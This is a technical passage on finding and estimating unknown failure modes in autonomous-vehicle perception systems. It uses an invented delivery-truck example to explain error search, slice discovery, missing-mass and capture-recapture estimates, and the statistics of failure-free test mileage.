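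Public filings are not a fair sample of failures. A driverless taxi that hits a pole in an American city leads to a public filing, but a warehouse robot that drives into a pallet probably just gets repaired. The filings also don't show how safe the cars are overall. Waymo says its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and a list of recalls can't confirm or refute that.

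The missing evidence on what expert analysis achieves is in the companies' own worksheets. Outsiders would need to see which hazards a team wrote down before launch, which of them tests later confirmed, and what the company changed as a result. If a worksheet entry led someone to put a hard edge in front of a pole in an alley where no car had ever hit one, that would count in the method's favour, but it would not appear in a recall filing.

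## Finding failures by searching a model's errors

Crash reports reveal a failure only after it has happened in traffic. A company can look for failures earlier by running its trained detector on labelled pictures, picking out the ones the detector gets wrong, and asking what they have in common. Nobody has to imagine the failure beforehand, so this search can turn up problems that no one would have raised at a meeting.

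Finding the errors takes work, because a person has to check each picture and most street pictures are easy. Developers often save money by checking only the cases where the model's confidence is low. This misses the errors a model makes with high confidence, which are unknown unknowns in the narrow sense.

### Paying people to fool a classifier

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine* (2011), studied programs that scan web pages for hate speech or adult content so that advertisers can avoid those pages. They show why checking pages at random works badly. If one page in a thousand contains hate speech and the program is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds of page, a reviewer has to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the program passed as harmless, and will also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it wrongly flagged.

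The researchers instead paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, to look for pages that the program would misclassify. At first, players received one cent for every five pages they submitted and up to 50 cents for each page the program got wrong. Players sometimes waited hours for a human to judge their pages, so the researchers changed the game to show the program's answer immediately. Players then submitted mostly harmless pages that the program had flagged, because those errors were the easiest to find. A truck company that paid the same for every error would probably receive many examples of posters and shop-window dummies mistaken for people, and very few of real people the system had missed.

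The final version had a separate task for each kind of error, and the bonus for an error grew with the program's confidence. A page that the program got wrong with almost 100 percent confidence earned the full 50 cents, and one that it got wrong with 75 percent confidence earned less. A page that it got right with low confidence also earned a small bonus.

For comparison, reviewers checked pages in the usual way, by dividing the confidence scores into equal bands and drawing the same number of pages from each. This finds more errors than a purely random sample.

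| Program | Errors among pages from the confidence bands | Errors among pages from players |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | More than 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

The program had been completely confident that the page was harmless in a quarter of the errors that players found. The usual check found mostly near misses. The errors players found also shared patterns, since a new model trained on some of them could classify the others fairly well.

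The percentages probably make the game look more effective than it was. Players saw the program's answer before they submitted a page, so they could discard failed attempts, while the usual check counted every page. The 27 percent is therefore a poor guide to how much effort each error took. Both the game and an FMEA meeting involve brainstorming, but the game's players had the advantage of learning within seconds whether an idea was right.

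Google later announced a similar contest for pictures, according to Android Police's *machine learning faces its toughest challenge yet discerning doughnuts from bagels* (2021). It separated "rare" cases, such as an obscure breed of dog, from "tricky" ones, such as a familiar object at a confusing angle. For the truck, a man on stilts would be rare and a child seen from steeply above would be tricky. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives players more help by showing them a simple rule that approximates how the model reaches its confident answers and challenging them to find an exception. If the rule were "anything on wheels is not a pedestrian", most people would think of a person in a wheelchair.

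### Spending a limited labelling budget

A company often has a fixed collection of pictures and can check only a small part of it. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) uses an algorithm to choose which pictures a person should check.

The researchers first created a model with a known blind spot by training it to distinguish cats from dogs using only pictures of black dogs and non-black cats. A model can separate these pictures by colour alone, in which case it will confidently label a white dog a cat. The researchers then took the test pictures that the model had labelled as cats with a confidence above 0.65 and allowed the algorithm to check the true labels of a fifth of them.

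The algorithm sorts the pictures into groups with similar features and similar confidence, and has a person check one picture from each group. After that, it always picks the group with the highest score. Leaving out an adjustment for groups that are running out of pictures, the score is

average payoff + √(2 ln *N* / *n*)

where *N* is the number of checks so far and *n* is the number in this group. In the cat and dog experiment, a check that found an error was worth 0.8 and one that found nothing cost 0.2. The square root is a bonus for groups that the algorithm has rarely tried.

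Suppose the truck's developers apply this method to pictures in which the detector confidently finds nobody. After 100 checks, 50 of them in loading yards, they have found 30 missed people in the yards. The yards' score is the average reward plus the bonus, or 0.4 + 0.43 = 0.83. Four checks in car parks have found no missed people, so the car parks' score is −0.2 + 1.52 = 1.32, and the next check goes to a car park. If five more checks there also find no one, the yards will have the higher score again.

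On the cat and dog pictures, the algorithm concentrated on white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and checked white cats less often, which were in the model's training data. It did better than checking random pictures, the model's least confident answers, or the pictures least like the training data.

The researchers had created this blind spot themselves, and colour is easy to detect. They say that the method needs errors that cluster together and features that set them apart, and that no algorithm can do better than blind search without such features. If the features used for grouping don't capture the shadow at a person's feet, the people the model missed on the steel loading ramp will be scattered over many groups, and the algorithm will have no pattern to guide its search.

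*VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) applies a similar idea to a small vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures. The search can sample any source of pictures, but it samples more often from those where the model has failed more often. The developers started it with their own guesses about what would go wrong. After several rounds, the search had rewritten all of these guesses and found kinds of failure that none of them had covered, including refusals to answer and gibberish arithmetic. This is the developers' own account, but it seems plausible that a meeting about picture recognition would not have predicted gibberish arithmetic.

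### From single errors to slices

Slice discovery algorithms look for slices, which are subsets of the data that share a trait and have a higher error rate than average. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, point out that collecting all the errors would meet the error-rate requirement but teach nobody anything. A folder of 500 missed pedestrians, for example, doesn't tell anyone what to fix. The images in a slice also need to share a trait that people can understand.

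For the truck's detector, a typical search goes like this:

1. The developers run the detector on labelled pictures that they kept out of training. Models often fit their training pictures almost perfectly, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) notes, so errors on those would reveal little.
2. Another neural network turns each picture into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Similar pictures get similar numbers.
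3. A clustering algorithm groups the pictures by their embeddings and by whether the detector was wrong. Some groups will contain similar pictures that the detector mostly gets wrong.
4. A person looks at each of these groups and describes it, for instance as "people with umbrellas".

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) found in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* that people often get the last step wrong. They trained a model to recognize objects in everyday photographs and ran two slice discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, on its errors. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 pictures and described where they thought the model did badly. Some of the groups were random errors, included for comparison.

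The researchers then tested the descriptions on a wider sample of matching pictures. For example, if a student had written "broccoli on pizza", they measured how well the model found broccoli in other pictures of it on pizza. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those pictures was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object. They found enough pictures to test 136 of the 180 descriptions.

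| Source of the 20 pictures | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino was clearly better than random errors, since the difference for PlaneSpot could be due to chance. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 pictures in a group were no more reliable, with 60 percent correct compared with 61 percent for the two algorithms overall.

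An algorithm that groups similar pictures with errors can suggest a weakness the model doesn't have. Suppose 200 test pictures show a person with an umbrella and the detector misses 20 of them, which is 10 percent and no worse than its average. The algorithm may collect those 20 and leave out the other 180. The engineers then see only misses, and the company spends a month photographing umbrellas unnecessarily. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) offers a tool for avoiding this. It tries to collect every picture that fits a description, including those the model gets right, so that the team can test whether the model does worse on such pictures.

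People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each group, and all three agreed on a description for only a quarter of the groups that the algorithms had produced. For 30 percent, they gave three different descriptions. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could use this disagreement by discussing several candidate descriptions. The students had no special knowledge of the pictures, so a test driver and a perception engineer might do better, but they too should check their description on new pictures before acting on it.

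### Models that propose the slices

Language models can now write the descriptions as well as lists of hazards. In *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads a short description of the task and suggests conditions that might cause errors, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. The system derives others from captions of pictures in the dataset. A vision-language model then scores each object from 0 to 1 for how well it fits each condition, and the system keeps a condition only if the detector makes more errors as the score goes up. It kept dumpsters that look like trucks, but it rejected very distant cars because errors did not rise consistently with the score. It had too few pictures to decide about cars largely hidden by trees.

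To evaluate the system, three experienced researchers studied the errors of several detectors and defined 21 kinds of failure, and annotators marked the objects that matched each kind. Of the ten objects that the system ranked highest for each kind, an average of 73 percent were correct matches, compared with 63 percent for an earlier tool, *HiBug2* (2025). The system's average was 62 percent when it used only the language model's general suggestions and 21 percent when it used only suggestions from the captions.

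This result is weaker support for starting from what people already know than it looks, because the test favours that approach. The answer key contained only failures that the three experts had defined. Everywhere else, Zhang and colleagues replaced the detectors' predictions with the correct answers, so the system could get no credit for finding a failure the experts had overlooked. The benchmark is good for comparing tools on known kinds of failure, but it can't measure how many unknown ones they find.

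The system's results helped improve a detector. Further training on all available bicycle pictures raised its average precision for bicycles, a standard score out of 100, from 27.2 to 28.6. When the researchers gave extra weight to pictures of bicycles partly hidden by a person, one of the slices they had found, the score reached 33.6.

*CB-SLICE* (2026) tries to show why a slice is difficult. It uses a type of model that first predicts concepts people have names for, then combines them into an answer. A detector built this way might miss a wheelchair user because it fails to recognize the wheelchair, or because it recognizes both the person and the wheelchair but has rarely seen them together. In the second case, the developers should look for more pictures of the combination. The method works less well if the list of concepts is incomplete, and the list would probably leave out a concept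 like "no shadow at the feet".

### Conditions that the data lack

Searching a model's errors can only find failures on images in the test data. If those data contain no large mirrors, the search can't show how badly the detector would do in front of the two movers. Zhang and colleagues name the dataset's coverage as a basic limit of slice discovery.

A list of risks can at least make such gaps visible. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, asked a language model for conditions that make pedestrians hard to detect, reviewed its answers, and kept six that a program could recognize: night, glare, blur, crowds, small or distant people, and people close to vehicles. Each condition had a weight, and the program picked the 200 pictures with the highest total weight from a pool of 1,000. The detector missed at least one pedestrian under a listed condition in 98.5 percent of these pictures,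 compared with 34 percent of 200 random pictures.

Most of that difference comes from how Hüger counts. A picture could score only if it fell under a listed condition, and just 366 of the 1,000 did, so a typical random sample could reach no more than about 37 percent. The very small detector evidently missed at least one person in nearly every picture that fell under a listed condition, however Hüger chose them. The coverage report that the method requires may be the more useful result. It showed that the pool contained two night pictures and three with glare, far too few to test either condition.

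Developers can also generate pictures of conditions missing from their data. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) used an image generator to alter real photographs of vehicles and reports 81 pictures of cars that misled a driving detector. These pictures caused 46 misses, 27 false detections and 24 wrong classifications, so some caused more than one error. A second model then had to explain each failure, but it often explained failures that had not occurred and, like the students with their tidy groups, could make those explanations convincing.

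A generated picture is a fair test only if people can tell what it shows. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) has several people judge each picture and treats an error as meaningful only if they can recognize the object. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) reduces this work by training a program to do most of the checking and sending only the doubtful pictures to a person.

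Editing can also make the old labels wrong. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) shows a case where changing the weather also changed the positions and colours of vehicles. If the truck's developers turn a daylight picture into dusk and the generator paints over the pedestrian, the detector is right to draw no box, but the old label makes this look like a miss. The same paper found that the generator seemed unable to produce certain combinations of attributes, probably because of its own biases. Once somebody has thought of mirrors, developers can use a generator to add one to any street, but the generated pictures will still leave out some combinations.

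*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) automates something close to the 2011 game. Given a picture, one model learns to generate questions that another model will answer wrongly, and a verifier checks whether each question was fair and whether the answer was correct. This removes the slow human judge, but the results then depend on the verifier's accuracy. If the verifier has the same blind spot as the model under test, it will accept the wrong answer.

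### Faults that the labels share

Ordinary test pictures have the same problem. If annotators also skipped the half-hidden people in the test data, clustering will not find them.

Gannamaneni and colleagues let experts define the traits that matter for safety, such as a pedestrian's age, clothing colour or how much of the body is hidden. A vision model called CLIP labels each person with these traits, and a program searches for combinations where the pedestrian detector has a high error rate. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that CLIP's mistakes are sometimes related to the detector's, perhaps because a dark or distant figure is hard for both, although many such methods assume the mistakes are unrelated.

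Suppose the test data contain 100 wheelchair users. The labelling model recognizes 60 of the wheelchairs, and the detector misses 6 of those people. The labelling model overlooks the other 40 wheelchairs, which are darker or farther away, and the detector misses 24 of those people. The slice labelled "wheelchair" therefore has an error rate of 10 percent, but the true rate for all 100 people is 30 percent. Gannamaneni and colleagues derive a correction, but the full version requires someone to check by hand how the labelling model's mistakes are related to the detector's.

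Hüger's ranking has a similar weakness, which he acknowledges. His program relied on the detector's own output to recognize crowds, small figures and people close to vehicles. If the detector finds nobody in a sharp daylight picture, the program recognizes none of these conditions and puts the picture at the bottom of the ranking. The search is therefore least likely to check people the detector has missed completely.

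### From a guess to a slice, and back to the pipeline

In the invented session on labelling, a test driver mentioned workers who push wire cages taller than themselves. To follow up on this guess, the truck's developers can type "person pushing a wire cage" into a tool that ranks their recordings by how well they match the description, collect 300 examples, and have new annotators mark every visible person. The detector misses 84 of the 300 workers, or 28 percent, compared with an average miss rate of 6 percent (also invented).

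The developers then split the pictures by whether the worker is behind the mesh or in front of it. The detector misses the worker in 78 of the 150 pictures taken through the mesh, and in 6 of the 150 with the worker in front. The problem is therefore people behind mesh, not the cage itself, which makes the driver's guess more exact.

The error rate on the road could be the same whether the fault lies in the labelling or in the data requests, so the company looks up people behind mesh in the training data to decide which to fix. If there are 2,000 and annotators boxed only 200 of them, the labelling is at fault, and the company should change the instruction that tells annotators to skip anyone behind a fence. If annotators boxed everyone but there are only 12 such people, the data requests are at fault, and better labelling instructions won't help.

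A search can also start without a guess about what causes the failures. Suppose a clustering algorithm groups images of people on steel loading ramps whom the detector missed. One engineer describes them as workers in reflective vests, another as people on metal, and a third notices that nobody casts a shadow. The images alone don't show which feature causes the misses, so the engineers photograph the same worker in the same vest on steel and on concrete, with and without a lamp that casts a shadow. The detector misses him on both surfaces whenever he has no shadow.

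People in a meeting were unlikely to come up with that result, but they can now explain it. The developers add a row to the data-collection step of their FMEA, noting that nearly all the training pictures contain shadows, and ask the collection crew why. The crew may well know the reason already. For instance, they might stay in the depot on grey days because rain spots the lenses.

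## What can be inferred about failures nobody has listed

Once the truck's developers have held their meetings, searched the detector's errors and fixed everything they found, they can't describe the failures that remain, but they can use counts they already have to estimate how much they have missed.

### Many rare conditions add up

Suppose that 1,000 different triggering conditions, such as the movers' mirror and the steel ramp without shadows, can make the truck behave hazardously, and that it meets each one on average once in 10 million km. All the numbers here are invented. Each condition is so rare that a team could reasonably ignore it, but together they occur on average once in 10,000 km. Ten trucks that each drive 200 km a day cover that distance in five days.

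The company now drives 1 million km and fixes every condition that turns up. The chance that a given condition does not turn up is e<sup>−0.1</sup>, or about 90.5 percent, so the truck meets about 95 of the 1,000. Together, the other 905 still occur about once every 11,000 km, so the testing has lengthened the average distance between surprises by only about a tenth.

If experts had instead listed and fixed 300 of the conditions, one of the remaining 700 would still occur about every 14,000 km. The test drive would have had to cover nearly 3.6 million km to find as many, so the meetings would have saved a great deal of driving. But they can't guarantee that few failures remain. To get down to one surprise in a million kilometres, the company would have to fix 990 of the 1,000 conditions. In reality, nobody would know that there were 1,000, because a worksheet with 300 finished rows doesn't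 show whether 10 conditions are missing or 700.

This also assumes that every fix works. Koopman warns in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that retraining a model on a known problem sometimes fails to fix it, and cites Waymo's trouble with school buses. If only half of the 300 fixes work, the truck still encounters a surprise about once every 11,800 km.

### How likely the next surprise is to be new

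The developers can use the number of conditions they have met exactly once to estimate the missing mass, which is the probability that the next condition will be of a kind they have never met. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good developed this method at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023).

To see how it works, suppose an engineer writes each of the truck's first 100 surprises on a card. She draws one card at random and checks whether the other 99 include the same kind of surprise. They don't if that kind occurred exactly once. If 90 of the cards show such kinds, the card she drew had a 90 percent chance of being new to somebody who had seen only the rest. As long as the surprises come in no particular order, surprise number 101 is in almost the same position as that card. The estimate is therefore

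missing mass ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all events

The same answer follows from algebra. If a kind makes up a share *p* of all events, the chance that it is absent from *n* events is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so on average it adds *p*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> to the missing mass. The chance that it occurs exactly once is *np*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>. Dividing this by *n* gives *p*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>, which differs from the kind's average contribution to the missing mass only by a factor of 1 − *p*, and that factor is almost 1 for rare kinds.

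In the invented example, a million kilometres would produce about 100 surprises, with roughly 90 conditions occurring once and 5 occurring twice. The estimated chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is 90/100 = 0.9, close to the true value of 905/1,000 = 0.905. The developers can make this estimate without knowing how many conditions exist. They can also divide 90 by the distance to estimate how often new kinds of surprise occur, which is about once every 11,000 km.

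A formula by Chao (1984) estimates a lower limit for the total number of kinds. It takes the number of kinds already seen and adds the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. Here that gives 95 + 90²/(2 × 5) = 905, compared with the true 1,000. If 4 kinds had been seen twice instead of 5, the second term would rise from 810 to about 1,010, so the estimate depends heavily on a few repeat sightings.

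The Good-Turing estimate is steadier. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its average squared error for *n* events at no more than about 0.62/*n*, whatever the distribution. For 100 events, the typical error is therefore at most about 0.08. That is accurate enough to distinguish a missing mass of 0.9 from one of 0.5, but not to show that it is below 0.001. If every kind of surprise among the 100 had occurred at least twice, the estimate would be zero, and nobody should believe it. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator of the missing mass can be consistent for every distribution, so collecting more data doesn't always solve this problem.

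For perception, a greater difficulty is deciding what counts as one kind. Suppose the engineers sort the 1,000 conditions into ten broad families, such as "reflections" and "unusual posture", with 100 conditions in each. After 100 surprises they will have seen each family about ten times and none exactly once, so the estimate drops from 0.9 to about zero, although the sorting does not change which surprises the truck will meet. The lower figure would be meaningful only if fixing one condition in a family fixed all the others. The count also omits every miss that nobody noticed.

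A Good-Turing estimate applies only to the source that produced the events. *NOVA* (2026), which studies how far AI systems can discover new knowledge, applies it to a program that generates candidates. There it estimates the chance that another sample from the program's current version will be new, but doesn't cover candidates that this version can't produce. Similarly, 100 surprises from summer deliveries can't be used to estimate how many new ones will occur in the first snow.

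A company can still use the estimate to decide where to test next. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) describes an algorithm that estimates the missing mass of several sources and uses it to decide which to query. The "experts" in the title are random sources, not people, and for the truck they could be routes. If 30 of 40 surprises at the harbour occurred only once, compared with 4 of 40 in the suburbs, the next test drive should go to the harbour.

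A single example of a condition may also be too few to learn from. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to include conditions for which a machine-learning system has some examples, but too few. The paper applies this to sensing on small devices, but the idea also applies to driving. If the truck's developers want at least two examples of a condition before they trust the detector with it, about 99.5 percent of future surprises in the invented example will be conditions with fewer than two.

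### Heavy tails

How much a company gains by fixing the surprises it finds depends on how they are distributed. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary worlds in which a vehicle has an unsafe surprise once in a million miles. One has 100 kinds of surprise and the other has 100,000. In both, the company drives a billion miles and fixes everything it sees. The last row of the table adds the Good-Turing estimate.

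| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds the company sees | All, about ten times each | About 1 percent |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | Practically none left | 1.01 million miles |
| Estimated missing mass after the test | About 0 | 0.99 |

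The right-hand column shows a heavy tail, in which very many rare events together make up a large share of the risk. In this case, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand repairs hardly improve the vehicle. A company would also find out late which column described its vehicle. After the first 10 million miles, it would have had about ten surprises in either case. In the left-hand case, about nine of them would be of a type seen only once, and in the right-hand case, all ten would be.

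Nobody has shown that real traffic looks like the right-hand column, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. There are good reasons to suspect that it does, though. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) cites both the rarity of dangerous events and the enormous number of ways a traffic scene can vary. Just twenty yes-or-no circumstances, such as rain, darkness or a parked van, have more than a million combinations.

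Some of these combinations contain nothing unusual. In his essay on edge cases, Koopman describes a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign and a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. The vehicle should stop for the fixed sign, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. With the construction worker, it has to wait until the worker turns the sign around. A vehicle trained on plenty of people, poles and stop signs may still not be prepared for this difference.

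In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and Widen criticize ISO 21448 on this basis. The standard allows for later improvements but presumes that developers can find and mitigate enough hazards before release to make the risk reasonable, which may be impossible with a heavy tail. The blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that driving, failing and fixing may never be enough, so a vehicle also needs a way to detect unfamiliar situations.

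Simulation doesn't solve the problem because developers must still choose which events to simulate, even with a perfect simulator, as Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point out in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*. A delivery truck can drive a billion simulated miles without encountering a mirror if nobody has added one to the simulation.

An expert list of 300 separate conditions would achieve even less in the right-hand world, extending the distance between surprises from 1 million to 1.003 million miles. But one entry can cover a whole class of conditions. "A reflecting object is nearer than expected" covers mirrors, glass office blocks and polished tanker lorries. If a remedy such as a second type of sensor works for the whole class, it can deal with thousands of rare conditions at once. Listing classes is probably the best way for brainstorming to address a heavy tail,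 and the team can check that a remedy works across a class by testing it on members that nobody used when designing it.

### Comparing two teams' lists

A company that has independent lists of failures from two teams can estimate, without road testing, how many failures both teams missed. Biologists use the same method to count the fish in a pond. They mark some, release them, and check what share of a second catch is marked.

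Say that one team lists 40 failures, another lists 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's failures. If it found half of all failures too, its 50 are half of the total, which must be 100. In general,

total ≈ first list × second list / items on both

Together the teams have named 40 + 50 − 20 = 70 failures, so about 30 are still unlisted. The estimate of about 190 risks at the London warfarin clinic fits the same formula if partial matches count as half, which gives an overlap of about 23 between lists of 61 and 72.

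The result depends on how strictly the company matches items across the two lists. From the same lists, a lenient reader who finds 25 matches gets an estimated total of 80 failures, with 15 missing from both lists, while a strict reader who finds 15 matches gets 133, with 58 missing.

Shared training causes a more serious error, because it breaks the assumption that the second team is as good at finding the rest as it is at finding the first team's items. Suppose there are really 130 failures. Sixty are familiar from courses and conferences, and 70 are obscure:

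| | Exist | First team | Second team | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 60 | 30 | 36 | 18 |
| Obscure | 70 | 10 | 14 | 2 |
| Total | 130 | 40 | 50 | 20 |

The formula still gives 100, but the teams have missed 60 failures, twice as many as the estimate implies. Both teams found the familiar failures easily, which increased the overlap and made the lists look more complete than they are. A language model that learned from the same textbooks as the first team would be a poor second team for this estimate.

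Deliberately choosing teams with different backgrounds can cause the opposite error. A list by annotators and a list by optics engineers might share only 4 items, which gives an estimated total of 500. That estimate would be high mostly because the teams looked at different parts of the problem.

Failures that neither team could conceive of do not affect the calculation. If there were 500 more conditions like the detector's dependence on shadows, both lists would stay the same, and so would the estimate of 30 missing items. The company should treat the 30 as a rough minimum for the failures that people like these could have named. The estimate is a good reason to hold another meeting, but it is not evidence that only 30 failures remain.

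### What failure-free driving proves

A long record without accidents provides evidence even about failures that nobody has imagined. If the truck has a probability *p* of hitting someone on each delivery, the chance that it makes *n* deliveries without hitting anyone is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−*np*</sup> when *p* is small. For large values of *p*, such a clean record would be an unlikely stroke of luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5 percent:

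e<sup>−*np*</sup> = 0.05, so *np* = ln 20 ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 deliveries without a collision, the rule of three lets the company claim with 95 percent confidence that the truck hits someone on at most one delivery in 1,000. "95 percent confidence" means that a truck with a higher rate would pass this test less than 5 percent of the time. The limit covers all causes together, so the company does not need to know whether mirrors or missing shadows are the greater danger.

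Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a fatal accident to show that they are no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, points out that Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini, had made similar arguments in aerospace almost 25 years earlier.

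Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars' true death rate were 20 percent lower than that of human drivers, they would have to drive about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of demonstrating it. Injury rates can be tested in fewer miles because injuries are more common than deaths. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, the cars would need to drive about 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that their rate is no higher.

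When the paper appeared, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Fleets have since grown enough that distance is no longer the main obstacle for the largest company. At the paper's generous pace, the 4,488 vehicles in Waymo's 2026 recall would cover 275 million miles in less than four months. But those cars already carry passengers, so the evidence would come after the decision it was supposed to support. A company with ten delivery trucks, each driving 200 km a day, would need about 600 years to cover the same distance.

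ISO 21448 contains the same calculation. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the standard's example of an emergency brake that sometimes brakes for no reason. The acceptable rate of misfires comes from how often human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The required test distance is −ln(*α*) divided by the acceptable rate, where *α* is the permitted chance of passing a bad system. With *α* = 0.05, this is the rule of three. If the brake misfires during the test, the system fails and, depending on how severe the misfire was, the developers have to modify it and start a new test. They can't drive further until the average looks better, because a bad system would then have more than a 5 percent chance of passing.

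### Shorter tests with the help of a list

Betschinske and colleagues also review ways to shorten such tests, several of which depend on expert analysis. For example, not every needless stop hurts someone. Suppose a car is close behind in one case out of ten, and half of those drivers can't react in time. Only one stop in twenty then leads to a collision, so the acceptable rate of needless stops is twenty times higher and the test twenty times shorter. The statistics are simple, but someone has to establish both fractions, and they may depend on how the truck drives.

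Another shortcut is to estimate separately how often a condition occurs and how often the system fails in it. Once somebody has listed the mirror, the developers can use their yard to stage 300 crossings with a mirror. If the truck brakes every time, the rule of three puts the failure rate at no more than 1 percent. If ordinary traffic recordings show that such mirrors appear at most once in 10 million km, mirrors should cause at most one failure in a billion km. With 95 percent confidence in each number, the company can have at least 90 percent confidence in the result. No test drive could show this directly, but the calculation covers only mirrors.

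Redundant sensors can also reduce the amount of testing needed. If the camera and the radar each miss at most one pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same person at most once in a million. The company can then test each sensor on 3,000 pedestrians instead of testing the pair on 3 million. This calculation is wrong if some condition makes both sensors fail, so its reliability depends on how well the experts have looked for shared weaknesses. Betschinske and colleagues found serious gaps or shortcomings in every approach they reviewed and concluded that none can fully replace road testing.

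Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, compare staged scenarios with ordinary driving. Suppose a fault shows up in one of every 10,000 random traffic situations. A team that tests 1,000 random situations has a 90 percent chance of missing it. If the team has listed the right condition and its staged scenarios trigger the fault one time in 100, the chance of missing it in 1,000 tests falls to about 1 in 23,000. If the condition isn't on the list and none of the staged scenarios happens to include it, the tests will miss the fault. Neither kind of testing is always better, because each can miss faults the other would catch.

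Engineers can also use expert analysis to set a prior, a probability assigned before the test. Suppose they are 90 percent sure that the truck fails at most once in a million kilometres, and otherwise expect it to fail ten times as often. After 100,000 km without a failure, they can be about 96 percent sure, whereas the rule of three would require 3 million km for similar confidence. But if their analysis justified only 50 percent confidence at the start, the same test would raise it to only 71 percent. Zhao and colleagues stress that such results depend on representing the prior knowledge properly, and it is hard to say what probability a finished worksheet justifies.

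### Software updates and new cities

The rule of three assumes that the failure rate stays the same during and after the test. Zhao and colleagues note that software updates and changing surroundings may alter it. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post in the same mailing-list discussion as Ladkin's, Koopman (2025) writes that every update potentially invalidates previous experience and that some companies may update weekly.

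Suppose a fleet has driven 275 million miles without a death, but only the last 5 million with the current software. If all the miles count, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If only the last 5 million count, the limit is 60 deaths per 100 million miles, about 55 times as high. The true rate is probably much closer to the lower figure if the update only changed a menu on the passenger's screen. If the detector was completely retrained, the older miles may provide little evidence. Engineers have to judge how many of the older miles to count, because the rule of three does not determine this.

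Moving to a new city changes the driving conditions even if the software stays the same. The delivery truck may have driven 3 million km in the suburbs without an accident, which limits its accident rate there to one per million km. If it then moves to the port, where steel ramps are everywhere, the suburban record is little help in estimating its accident rate. The company has to count the distance driven in the port from zero, and 3,000 km without an accident gives a much weaker limit of one per 1,000 km.

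In both cases, the evidence depends on the operational profile, which describes how often each situation occurs in real use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use it to measure a classifier's reliability as the probability that it misclassifies a random input from actual operation. Suppose the detector misses 20 percent of people in glare and 1 percent of everyone else. It misses 10.5 percent of people in a test set where half are in glare, but about 1.4 percent on a route where 2 percent are in glare. A team can correct for this difference if it knows how common glare is. It can't for a condition nobody has listed, because it knows neither how common the condition is nor how badly the detector performs in it.

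### Weighting a list by severity

Counting every condition equally, as the invented example did, can undervalue expert lists because it ignores severity. Suppose instead that 50 of the 1,000 conditions make the truck miss a person, while the other 950 only make it brake needlessly. If missing a person does 100 times as much harm as braking needlessly, the total harm is 50 × 100 + 950 = 5,950 units. An expert team that lists 300 conditions, including 40 of the serious ones, removes 4,000 + 260 = 4,260 units, or 72 percent of the harm with 30 percent of the conditions. A test drive finds conditions regardless of severity, so the 95 it finds would remove about 10 percent of the harm.

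Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 percent of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure on average once in 5,000 years of operation. A thousand such bugs together cause as many failures as a single bug that causes one every five years. Fixing a thousand rare faults may therefore achieve very little, and a short list of the faults that cause the most failures can be worth more than a long list of rare ones.

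An average error can also hide how severe the failures are. *When and How Severely* (2026), which examines how sensor noise affects a driving model, argues that two disturbances with the same average error can carry different risks, because one may cause mostly mild failures and the other mostly severe ones. The paper therefore proposes two limits for each scenario, one on the amount of noise and one on the share of severe outcomes.

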